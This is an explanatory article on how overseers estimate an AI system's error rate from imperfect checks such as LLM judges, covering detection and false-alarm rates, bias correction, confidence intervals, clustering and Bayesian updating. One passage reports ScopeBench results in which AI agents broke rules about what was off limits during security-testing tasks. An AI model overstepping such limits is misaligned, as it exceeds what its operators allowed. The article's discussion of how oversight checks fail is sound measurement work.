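# Noisy verification of AI outputs: what imperfect checks can tell an overseer about error rates

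## What an overseer sees when checking an AI's answers

People who use an AI system need to know its *error rate*, the share of its outputs on a stated set of tasks that are wrong. The *overseer* is the person or organisation that decides how far to rely on the AI and checks its outputs to estimate this rate. A *check* is any procedure that marks an output as right or wrong, whether or not the mark is correct. The overseer sees only the marks on some of the outputs and has to infer the error rate from them.

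An AI's error rate depends on the stated set of tasks, and it can differ between a fixed set of test questions and the broader population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes between accuracy on each, according to ExecutiveGov.

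Suppose an electricity company lets an AI answer customers' questions about their bills. A clerk who recalculates a bill from the meter readings and compares the result with the AI's answer is doing a *ground-truth check*, a comparison with an answer, test or expert judgement that the overseer treats as correct. The clerk can still make mistakes. Recalculating every bill would defeat the purpose of having the AI, so the company will probably want a *proxy check*, a cheaper substitute for the ground truth. It could have a second large language model (LLM) mark each answer, acting as an *LLM judge*. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, presents such judges as a "scalable proxy for human preference". The company could also put each question to three different models and accept the answer if all three agree, which is a *consensus check*. Or it could wait for customers to ring back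 and dispute the figure, which would provide a *downstream signal*, evidence of an error that arrives after the output has gone out.

Organisations mix these methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over several steps, in commercial use. Of 31 deployed systems whose builders described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to validate outputs and 52% on LLM judges, and many used more than one method. Builders of coding agents could run the code against a test suite, but those building insurance agents had no such test and learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

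### Which outputs, and how good a check

An overseer has to decide which outputs to check and how good a check to apply, and people often confuse these two decisions. The electricity company might check all the answers, a random sample, or a chosen sample, such as the answers about unusually large bills. Checking only a sample is called a *spot check*, whatever the quality of the check. A spot check can be excellent, as when a senior clerk recalculates five bills out of a thousand, while an LLM judge that marks all thousand answers may still be close to useless.

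How the overseer picks the sample can distort the estimated error rate even if every answer is marked correctly. Say the AI gives 1,000 answers and reports low confidence in 100 of them. It gets 40 of those wrong, and 60 of the other 900. Its error rate is 10%, but an overseer who checks only the low-confidence answers will see 40%. Checking only those answers is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives a bad estimate of how common they are. To do both, some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* have experts check the responses in which an LLM judge has low confidence, plus a random share of the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general method, which is to sample at random within each confidence group and then weight the groups by their size. In the example, weighting 40% by one tenth and 6.7% by nine tenths gives the correct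 rate of 10%.

A reviewer can also miss errors solely because they check too few claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, assume a reviewer who judges every claim they check correctly but has time to check only a few. In their example, the reviewer checks 5 claims at random from a document with 40 claims, 2 of which are false. By their formula, the reviewer misses both false claims 76% of the time.

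What the reviewer should believe after finding nothing wrong depends partly on what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call the *prior*. Suppose the reviewer thought the document equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims. Out of 200 such documents, the 100 clean ones all pass, and so do about 76 of the 100 faulty ones. A document that passes is therefore clean in 100 cases out of 176, so five checks that found no errors have raised the reviewer's belief that the document is clean only from 50% to 57%. This updated belief is the *posterior*.

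A fixed number of checks becomes less informative as documents get longer. Bańka and Chudziak built documents from claims in FEVEROUS, a dataset that labels whether evidence supports each claim. Each faulty document had 2 unsupported claims, and the reviewer checked 5 claims per document. As document length increased from 10 claims to 80, the share of faulty documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%, and the probability that a passing document had no unsupported claims fell from 82% to 53%. To keep that probability at 80% or more, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim document.

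A reviewer needs to have looked at a good part of a document to vouch for it, but can estimate an AI's error rate from a small share of its outputs. If the AI errs about one time in ten, the reviewer can learn this from a random sample of a few hundred outputs about as well when the population is a million as when it is ten thousand. The reviewer still updates a prior to a posterior, but each is now a distribution over the possible error rates.

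### Noise and bias

The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" across repeated measurements. It defines systematic error as the part that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is also called *noise*, and systematic error is also called *bias*.

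Random sampling is the simplest source of noise. If an AI errs 10% of the time and the overseer picks 100 outputs at random, the batch will rarely contain exactly 10 errors. One batch might have 8 and the next 13. The *variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance from the expected count, which here is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. The *standard deviation* is its square root, or 3 errors.

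Noise is *Gaussian* if it follows the bell curve. If its average is zero, the variance alone describes it. The University of Maryland's *Random vs Systematic Error*, a set of physics notes, gives the usual rule that 68% of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Error counts in a batch of 100 roughly follow this rule. About 76% of batches contain between 7 and 13 errors, and 97% contain between 4 and 16. These percentages are slightly higher than the rule's because counts are whole numbers and the ranges include both ends.

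The noise in an estimated error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. An estimate from one batch has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and combining four batches reduces it to 1.5.

Checking more answers does not reduce bias. If the electricity company's clerk works from last year's tariff, recalculating a thousand more bills will repeat the same mistake a thousand times. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured something similar in an audit of three commercial AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Under a strict instruction to refute each suspected error if there was any defensible way to do so, AI reviewers upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors in a sample of the notes. Under a lenient instruction, with the same model, evidence and settings, they upheld 79.0%. Depending on the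 standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as faulty. Auditing more notes would have made each figure more precise but would not have brought them closer together. Fox and colleagues treat neither standard as the correct one, but a hospital that wanted notes judged by one standard would get a badly biased answer from an audit that used the other.

Random checking mistakes can bias an overseer's count of an AI's errors. Imagine a clerk who gets one mark in ten wrong at random, whether the answer being checked is right or wrong. In a batch with 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones, this clerk will on average flag 9 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, making 18 flags for 10 errors. The count is too high because there are far more right answers to flag by mistake than wrong answers to miss.

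### Detection, false alarms and J

So an overseer needs two numbers to describe a check. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the check marks as wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that it marks as wrong. If a batch has 20 wrong outputs and the check flags 15 of them, the detection rate is 75%; if it also flags 8 of the 80 right ones, the false-alarm rate is 10%. (Medical statisticians say "sensitivity" for the detection rate, and "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate.)

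A single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a check catches errors. If 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, a check that passes everything unread is correct 90% of the time but catches none of the errors. Some real checks also lean toward passing everything. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports tests in which AI models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model's verdict was mistaken were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

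A check's *discrimination*, or *J* (after the statistician W. J. Youden), is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a check that passes everything. It is also 0 for a coin toss, which flags half the wrong outputs and half the right ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows why J is a natural measure to use. When two AIs' error rates differ, J is the fraction of that difference that appears, on average, in the rates at which the check flags their outputs. If the error rates are 10 points apart, a check with J = 0.7 will give flag rates 7 points apart on average.

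The overseer can't work out either rate from the marks alone. Measuring them takes a *calibration set*, meaning outputs that both the check and a trusted source have marked. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Noisy but Valid* by running an LLM judge on a small dataset with ground-truth labels and counting how often the judge agrees with the labels on each kind of output. Another approach is to plant errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. This gives a detection rate, at least for errors of the planted kind. An expert would still have to go through the reviewers' other complaints one by one to find out how many were false alarms.

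### One AI, three checks

In this example, an overseer checks random batches of 100 outputs from an AI with a true error rate of 10%, using one of three checks. The perfect check makes no mistakes. The good check detects 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so J = 0.7. The weak check detects 60% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 30%, so J = 0.3. The average batch contains 10 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, which gives the following expected counts.

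| Check | J | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Total flagged | Wrong outputs passed | Right outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Good | 0.7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 2 | 81 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 6 | 27 | 33 | 4 | 63 |

The overseer sees only the total share of answers flagged. An overseer who takes that share for the error rate will believe that the same AI has an error rate of 10%, 17% or 33%, depending on the check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the raw share is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Each imperfect check has one exception, an error rate at which misses and false alarms cancel. For the good check it is 33%, but an overseer who doesn't know the AI's error rate can hardly count on it being there. An overseer who knows the check's miss and false-alarm rates can correct the distortion,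 but the corrected estimate is noisier.

Individual flags are also unreliable, since most of the outputs that either check flags are in fact correct. The good check flags 17 outputs, of which 8 are wrong, and the weak check flags 33, of which 6 are wrong.

These invented checks are in the range of real ones. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety rule. One judge had J = 0.61 and flagged 19.6% of the responses; the other had J = 0.49 and flagged 11.6%. The judge with the lower J came closer to the true figure because it raised fewer false alarms. It also had higher plain accuracy, but it was worse at telling a safer AI from a less safe one. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. It accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the incorrect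 ones, giving a detection rate of 59.8%, a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and a J of about 0.44.

A lower J also means each mark carries less information. Suppose the overseer begins by thinking error rates of 10% and 20% are equally likely, then checks one random output, and the check flags it. With the perfect check, the probability that the rate is 20% rises from 50% to 67%. With the good check it rises to 59%, and with the weak check to only 52%.

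In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), the economist Joshua Gans models each check as giving the overseer the AI's true error on a task plus Gaussian noise. The variance of that noise alone then measures the quality of a check, so an overseer can put a careful clerk and a cheap LLM judge on the same scale and ask how many checks by one are as informative as a single check by the other.

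## How pass-or-fail checks become a measurement with Gaussian noise

Gans's model treats each check as a noisy number, but most real checks only mark an output right or wrong. When the electricity company's clerk marks one bill as wrong, the company learns very little about how often the AI errs. The average of many such marks is close to the kind of noisy number Gans's model uses, and the overseer can work out how noisy it is.

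### Averaging the marks of a perfect check

If a wrong output scores 1 and a right one scores 0, the average score is the error rate, *e*. When *e* is 0.1, a wrong output lies 0.9 above the average and a right one lies 0.1 below it. The variance of one score is then 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. For any error rate, the same calculation gives *e*(1 − *e*).

The variances of independent outputs add up, so the number of errors among *n* outputs has variance *n* × *e*(1 − *e*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*². The observed error rate therefore has variance

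*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*

For a batch of 100 and an error rate of 10%, this again gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

The bell shape comes from the *central limit theorem*. If you average *n* independent draws from any distribution with a finite variance, subtract the true mean and multiply by √*n*, the result approaches a Gaussian as *n* grows, with mean zero and the same variance as a single draw. A single mark can only be 0 or 1, but the distribution of the average of 100 marks already looks like a bell curve if errors are common enough. The theorem describes the limit and doesn't specify how large *n* has to be for the approximation to be good.

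*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this textbook result to AI benchmarks when most were reported without error bars. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a "super-population" of possible questions, so the score estimates a skill, not just the result on those questions. Its formula for the noise uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate. Extending 1.96 standard deviations either side of the observed rate gives a *95% confidence interval*, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. For an overseer who finds 10 errors in 100 outputs, the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%.

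Comparing two AIs is harder because both estimates are noisy. If each AI has an error rate of 10% and the overseer checks a separate batch of 100 for each, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Miller recommends giving both AIs the same questions, since some of the noise cancels if they tend to get the same ones wrong. Even so, in a worked example where the two AIs' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five.

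### Correcting for an imperfect check

Write *d* for an imperfect check's detection rate and *f* for its false-alarm rate. A share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and the check flags a fraction *d* of those. The remaining 1 − *e* are right, and it flags a fraction *f* of those. The flag rate *r* is therefore *de* + *f*(1 − *e*). Since *J* is *d* − *f*, this simplifies to

*r* = *f* + *Je*

An overseer who knows *f* and *J* can solve for the error rate:

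*e* = (*r* − *f*) / *J*

With the good check, an average batch has 17 flags, and (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.7 gives the correct 10%. With the weak check, an average batch has 33 flags, and (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.3 also gives 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in a paper on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test. The correction fails if *J* is zero, because the flag rate is then the same whatever the AI's error rate.

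The correction removes the bias but magnifies the noise. Subtracting *f* shifts every estimate by the same amount and leaves the scatter alone. Dividing by *J* stretches the scatter by a factor of 1/*J*, so the variance of the corrected estimate is

*r*(1 − *r*) / (*nJ*²)

Any uncertainty about *f* and *J* themselves comes on top of this.

For the good check and a batch of 100, the variance is 0.17 × 0.83 / (100 × 0.49), or about 0.0029, and the standard deviation is 5.4 points. For the weak check, the variance is 0.33 × 0.67 / (100 × 0.09), or about 0.025, and the standard deviation is 15.7 points. To match the precision of 100 perfect checks, the overseer needs about 320 good checks or 2,730 weak ones. The weak check is so imprecise because a change in the AI's error rate changes the number of flagged outputs by much less than chance does. If the error rate rose by 5 points, the weak check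 would flag only 1.5 more outputs per batch on average, while the standard deviation of that count due to chance is 4.7.

A corrected estimate can be negative. With the weak check, this happens whenever a batch has fewer than 30 flags, which is true of 23% of batches. With the good check, it happens in about 2% of batches. An overseer who averages estimates from many batches should keep the negative ones, since replacing them with zero would raise the average.

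This happened with real data in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). AI agents were given security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule about what was off limits. An LLM judge then looked for rule-breaking in the runs where the agent had not handed in a solution. A human expert reviewed a sample of the judged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found that the judge had a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The judge flagged 22.7% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.8, which the correction lowers to 14.6%. It flagged 9.3% of the runs by another model, Trinity Large Thinking. That is slightly below the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone, so the formula gives a rate just below zero, which *ScopeBench* rounds up to zero.

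Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first tested the correction in simulations, with a judge whose *J* was 0.6. They tried 21 true accuracies, each with 10,000 simulated sets of 1,000 answers. Intervals based on the judge's raw marks almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled. Corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and treated the human votes as the truth. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The corrected intervals, which included the uncertainty about the judge's own error rates, were wide, averaging between 18 and 27 points.

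Correcting the raw rate removes its bias but adds noise, which can make the estimate less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2003 result from epidemiology that the corrected estimate sometimes has a larger average squared error than the raw one. For example, if the AI's error rate were 25%, the good check would flag 27.5% of outputs, so the raw rate would be only 2.5 points too high. With a batch of 100, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 5.1 points for the raw rate and 6.4 points for the corrected one. With a batch of 1,000, the errors would be 2.9 and 2.0 points, because more checks reduce the noise but not the bias. An overseer with a small batch might therefore do better with the raw rate, but only if the true rate is near the point where misses and false alarms cancel.

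Since the variance depends on 1/*J*², small differences in *J* between poor judges change it a lot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports *J* for two judges marking two models' answers to exam questions in maths and biology. The values range from 0.67 down to 0.09, so 1/*J*² ranges from about 2 to about 113. Mistral Large had the lowest value, on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The same judge had a *J* of 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, so an overseer can't assume that a *J* measured on one AI's outputs holds for another's.

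### Rare errors

The Gaussian description is inaccurate when errors are rare. If an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no errors (0.999 to the power of 100 is 0.905), and another 9% contain exactly one. The overseer's estimate is therefore nearly always 0% or 1%, and never close to the true 0.1%. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would have 38% of its area below zero, even though an error count can't be negative.

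How close the distribution is to a Gaussian depends on how many errors the overseer can expect to see, so a large number of checks isn't enough if nearly all of them find nothing. Checking 10,000 outputs of this AI would give a distribution with about the same shape as checking 100 outputs of an AI that errs 10% of the time, because the overseer would expect 10 errors in both cases.

An overseer who finds no errors can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If the error rate is *e*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* perfect checks is (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Finding no errors in 100 checks therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. To support a claim that an AI errs less than once in 1,000 outputs, the overseer needs about 3,000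 checks without an error.

This rule of three assumes that the check misses nothing. If it catches only a fraction *d* of errors and never raises a false alarm, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge monitoring transaction agents in production that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. It concludes that a flag rate of zero from such a judge can't bound the true error rate without independent human data. To calculate a limit, someone has to measure how often the judge catches errors. A known detection rate of 20% per output would give a limit of 15/*n*, but the measured fifth referred to defect patterns, and nobody had the rate for individual outputs.

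False alarms hurt the estimate more than misses do when errors are rare. The good check flags 10% of outputs from an AI that never errs and 10.07% of outputs from one that errs once in 1,000. To estimate the error rate with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the overseer would need about 1,000 perfect checks or 185,000 good ones, which is 185 times as many instead of 3.2 times. The overseer must also know *f* extremely precisely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concludes that, when policy violations are rare, most of the human checking should go to outputs that turn out to be fine, since only those can be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

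### Small batches

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the central limit theorem are unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is most obvious when an AI gets every question right or every question wrong, because the observed variance is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the overseer were certain. They show this happening with real models on a 20-question tool-use test, where other intervals extended past 100%.

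They also measured how often such intervals contain the truth. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 sets of answers to 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, making 80,000 datasets in total. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. *Bootstrap* intervals, computed by resampling the observed data thousands of times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

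Even with a shortfall of only 2.5 points, the misses can fall mostly on one side of the true rate. For the AI with an error rate of 10% and perfect checks in batches of 100, the whole interval lies below the true rate in 5.8% of batches and above it in only 1.0%. This happens because a batch with few errors also has a small observed variance, so the interval is narrowest when the AI looks better than it is. When the interval misses the true rate, it will therefore lead an overseer to trust the AI too much more often than too little.

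Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the *Wilson interval*, which includes every possible error rate within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate. It calculates the standard deviation from each possible rate instead of from the observed rate. For 10 errors in 100, the interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, and for zero errors in 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%.

The other replacement is Bayesian and starts from a prior in which all error rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely. After *k* errors in *n* perfect checks, the posterior is a *Beta distribution* with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, a curve that stays between 0 and 100% and can be lopsided. For 10 errors in 100 checks, its mean is 10.8%, and its middle 95% is almost identical to the Wilson interval. One objection is that the prior is arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing the true accuracies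 from narrower distributions than the prior assumed. The Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the data grew.

Miller and Bowyer et al. disagree mostly about how large a sample must be for the central limit theorem to apply. Miller relies on the theorem for benchmarks with many questions, while Bowyer et al. accept it for thousands of items but decline to name a threshold. For an AI with an error rate around 10%, the choice between a Gaussian interval and a better one moves the ends of the interval by a percentage point or two. The choice matters much more if the overseer has found no errors, or only one or two. There is little reason to use the Gaussian interval, since the better ones are just as easy to compute.

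### Noise that changes with the error rate

A simple Gaussian model gives each check a fixed noise variance, but the variance of a pass-or-fail check depends on the error rate, which the overseer is trying to estimate. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the estimate from a batch of 100. Estimates from imperfect checks are corrected first.

| True error rate | Perfect check | Good check (J = 0.7) | Weak check (J = 0.3) |
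|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.1 | 16.6 |

With a perfect check, the noise grows fivefold from the top row to the bottom one, but with the weak check it barely changes, because most of the scatter comes from the check's own mistakes. Fixed Gaussian noise therefore describes a weak check better than a good one. It still describes a perfect check reasonably well as long as the overseer already knows roughly how large the error rate is.

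Some tasks have numerical answers, and marking them right or wrong doesn't record how far off the AI was. Gans measures reliability on such tasks by the expected squared error. Suppose the errors in the AI's bill estimates are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of £10, so that the expected squared error is 100. A single squared error is a poor measurement of this. It falls below 100 in 68% of cases and below 46 in half of them, and in 5% it exceeds 384. So a user who checks one answer will usually think the AI is more accurate than it is, and will occasionally think it is much less accurate. The average of *n* squared errors has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*) times its mean, so reducing the noise to 10% takes 200 checks, by which point the average is roughly Gaussian.

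### Outputs that share a source

All these formulas assume that the outputs are independent. Marks can depend on each other because several judges miss the same errors, or because the outputs are related. If the AI misreads one tariff, it will get many bills wrong together, so the company learns much less from ten bills on that tariff than from ten bills on different tariffs.

Survey statisticians describe this with the *design effect*. If the outputs come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two outputs in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

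1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the batch of 100 consists of 20 groups of 5, with ρ = 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the standard deviation rises from 3 points to about 4.5, and the 100 checks give as much information as about 45 independent ones. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single check.

The effect is large on some benchmarks. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with *clustered* ones, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave the same precision as about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

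*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) varied how problems were grouped while keeping their number fixed. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Grouping had a much smaller effect on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Taking 40 tasks from 2 software projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, although Qiu estimates that those 40 tasks were equivalent to only 26 random ones.

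Asking the AI the same question several times also creates groups. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead would halve the variance.

Clustered standard errors need many groups to work. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they fell short of the intended coverage on small datasets, and only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate reached it. When Qiu resampled whole groups, 85% of the intervals contained the true score with 10 templates, but none did when all 40 coding tasks came from one project, since a single project contains no information about how projects differ. To fix this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions or other AIs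 and widens the ordinary interval to match, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

The 180 runs per agent in ScopeBench covered only 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the rules in 70% of its runs, before any correction for the judge's false alarms. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval from 63% to 77%. Caldwell and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead and got an interval from 57% to 82%.

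## How noise sets the speed of learning, and when beliefs settle on a wrong value

An overseer who knows how noisy each batch is can work out in advance how fast checking will narrow down the error rate. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with variance *v*, and each batch gives an estimate with Gaussian noise of variance *s*. After *t* batches, the posterior is also Gaussian, with variance

1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*s*)

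Statisticians call the inverse of a variance the *precision*. Each batch adds 1/*s* to the posterior precision, whatever its result. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the batch estimates, weighted by their precisions.

For the AI with an error rate of 10%, *s* is 9 squared percentage points with the perfect check, about 29 with the good check and about 246 with the weak one. Suppose the overseer initially expects an error rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first batch gives an estimate of 10%. The overseer's best guess then drops to 10.8% with the perfect check, 12.2% with the good check and only 17.1% with the weak one. The table gives the standard deviation of the overseer's belief, in percentage points, as the batches accumulate.

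| Batches of 100 | Perfect check | Good check (J = 0.7) | Weak check (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Getting down to 1 point takes 9 batches with the perfect check, 29 with the good one and 244 with the weak one. A mistaken prior also lasts longer when the check is noisy. The prior used here carries as much weight as 9 single outputs marked by the perfect check, or 246 marked by the weak one.

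### Choosing between two error rates

Often the overseer only has to make a decision. Suppose the electricity company will keep the AI if its error rate is 5% and withdraw it if the rate is 10%, and considers no other values. The company can keep track of the evidence as the logarithm of the odds between the two rates. A batch with estimate *x* adds the gap between the rates, times the distance of *x* from their midpoint, divided by *s*. If the true rate is 10%, *x* lies half a gap above the midpoint on average, so the average gain per batch is

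gap² / (2*s*)

This is 1.39 for the perfect check, 0.43 for the good one and 0.05 for the weak one. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 requires a gain of 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99), which takes about 3, 11 and 90 batches on average. The Gaussian formula slightly overestimates the number of batches for the perfect check, because that check is less noisy when the error rate is 5%. Calculating directly from the pass-or-fail marks gives 2.2, 9.4 and 89 batches.

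If the company stops after the number of batches that gives 99-to-1 odds on average, there is about a 6% chance that the evidence still favours the wrong rate.

*The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) analyzes how much many noisy signals are worth to someone who has to choose an action. After *n* independent signals, that person's expected payoff is lower than it would be if they knew the truth. For large *n*, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to ρⁿ/√*n*, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 called the signal's efficiency index. The index measures how much the signal's distributions under the two possible truths overlap, so a lower value means a better signal.

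If each signal is a batch with Gaussian noise, ρ is exp(−gap²/(8*s*)). For the choice between 5% and 10%, ρ is 0.71 for the perfect check, 0.90 for the good one and 0.987 for the weak one. Ignoring the √*n*, the company needs about 7 batches with the perfect check, 21 with the good one or 181 with the weak one to cut its expected loss tenfold.

The value of one more signal also falls exponentially, so demand grows only with the logarithm of the price cut. If batches became ten times cheaper, the company would buy about 7 more perfect batches or 181 more weak ones. Moscarini and Smith also show that everyone who buys enough signals will rank two kinds of signal in the same order, whatever their priors and stakes. With more than two candidate rates, the pair hardest to tell apart determines ρ. Adding a candidate rate of 30% to the company's list would therefore make almost no difference in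 the long run.

A small number of signals can have no practical value. Suppose the company is initially 95% sure that the error rate is 5%, and will withdraw the AI only if 10% becomes the more likely rate. One batch of perfect checks could change its decision, since 12 errors would be enough, and an AI with a 10% error rate makes at least that many in 30% of batches. One batch of weak checks would need 76 flags to change the decision, but an AI with a 10% error rate produces only 33 on average, so the company has little reason to run that batch unless it plans to run many more.

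The exponential rate depends on a gap between the candidate values. If the company's limit is 7.5% and the AI's error rate could be 7.4% or 7.6%, the overseer can't determine which it is with any practical number of checks, though a wrong decision would then do very little harm.

### An AI that changes between batches

So far the error rate has stayed fixed. In practice, developers update models and customers start asking different questions. Suppose the error rate moves at random between batches, with variance *q*. The overseer's uncertainty then grows by *q* before each batch and shrinks when the batch arrives. It stops falling once the two effects balance, at a variance of

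(−*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qs*)) / 2

If the rate typically moves by 1 point per batch (*q* = 1), the remaining standard deviation is 1.6 points with the perfect check, 2.2 with the good one and 3.9 with the weak one. Extra checks help less than they would with a stable AI. To halve the 3.9 points, the overseer would need about 13.5 times as many weak checks per batch, rather than the 4 times that would be enough with a stable AI.

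The best estimate also reacts more slowly when the check is noisy. Once the uncertainty has levelled off, the newest batch gets a weight of 28% with the perfect check and 6% with the weak one. If an update suddenly raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, the overseer's estimate moves halfway to the new rate in about 2 batches with the perfect check, 4 with the good one and 11 with the weak one.

An overseer who ignores the drift and averages all the batches will be overconfident. After 25 batches with the perfect check, the formula for a fixed error rate gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the average will typically be 2.9 points away from the AI's current error rate because most of the data is out of date.

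### The cost of measuring the check

The numbers above also depend on the overseer knowing the check's detection and false-alarm rates exactly. Suppose the overseer believes that the good check has a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it is really 13%. The check then flags 19.7% of the outputs, from which the overseer estimates an error rate of (0.197 − 0.10) / 0.7, or 13.9%. After 29 batches, the overseer is confident that this estimate is accurate to within about a point, but the true rate is about four points lower. Further batches will increase the overseer's confidence without correcting the estimate.

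Measuring the two rates on a calibration set replaces this hidden bias with an uncertainty that the overseer can calculate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate that includes it. If the calibration set contains *w* wrong outputs and *c* correct ones, the variance is

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *e*² *d*(1 − *d*)/*w* + (1 − *e*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*c* ] / *J*²

The first term in the brackets is the sampling noise from before, which shrinks toward zero as the check covers more outputs. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and they stay the same however many outputs the check covers.

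With 50 wrong and 50 right outputs in the calibration set, the good check cannot bring the standard deviation below 5.5 points, however many outputs it is run on. If the overseer instead ignored the check and had the trusted source mark 100 random outputs, the standard deviation would be 3 points.

The floor is so high because a few more or fewer false alarms in the calibration set, purely by chance, change the estimate a lot. The good check flags 5 of the 50 right outputs on average, but it could easily flag 7. The overseer would then put the false-alarm rate at 14% and estimate the AI's error rate at 4.5% instead of 10%. With 3 flags, the estimate would be 14.9%.

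Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because the AI's outputs are mostly right. A calibration set with 13 wrong outputs and 87 right ones would lower the floor from 5.5 to 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues propose first labelling about 10 outputs of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In their simulations with 200 calibration labels, this gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split.

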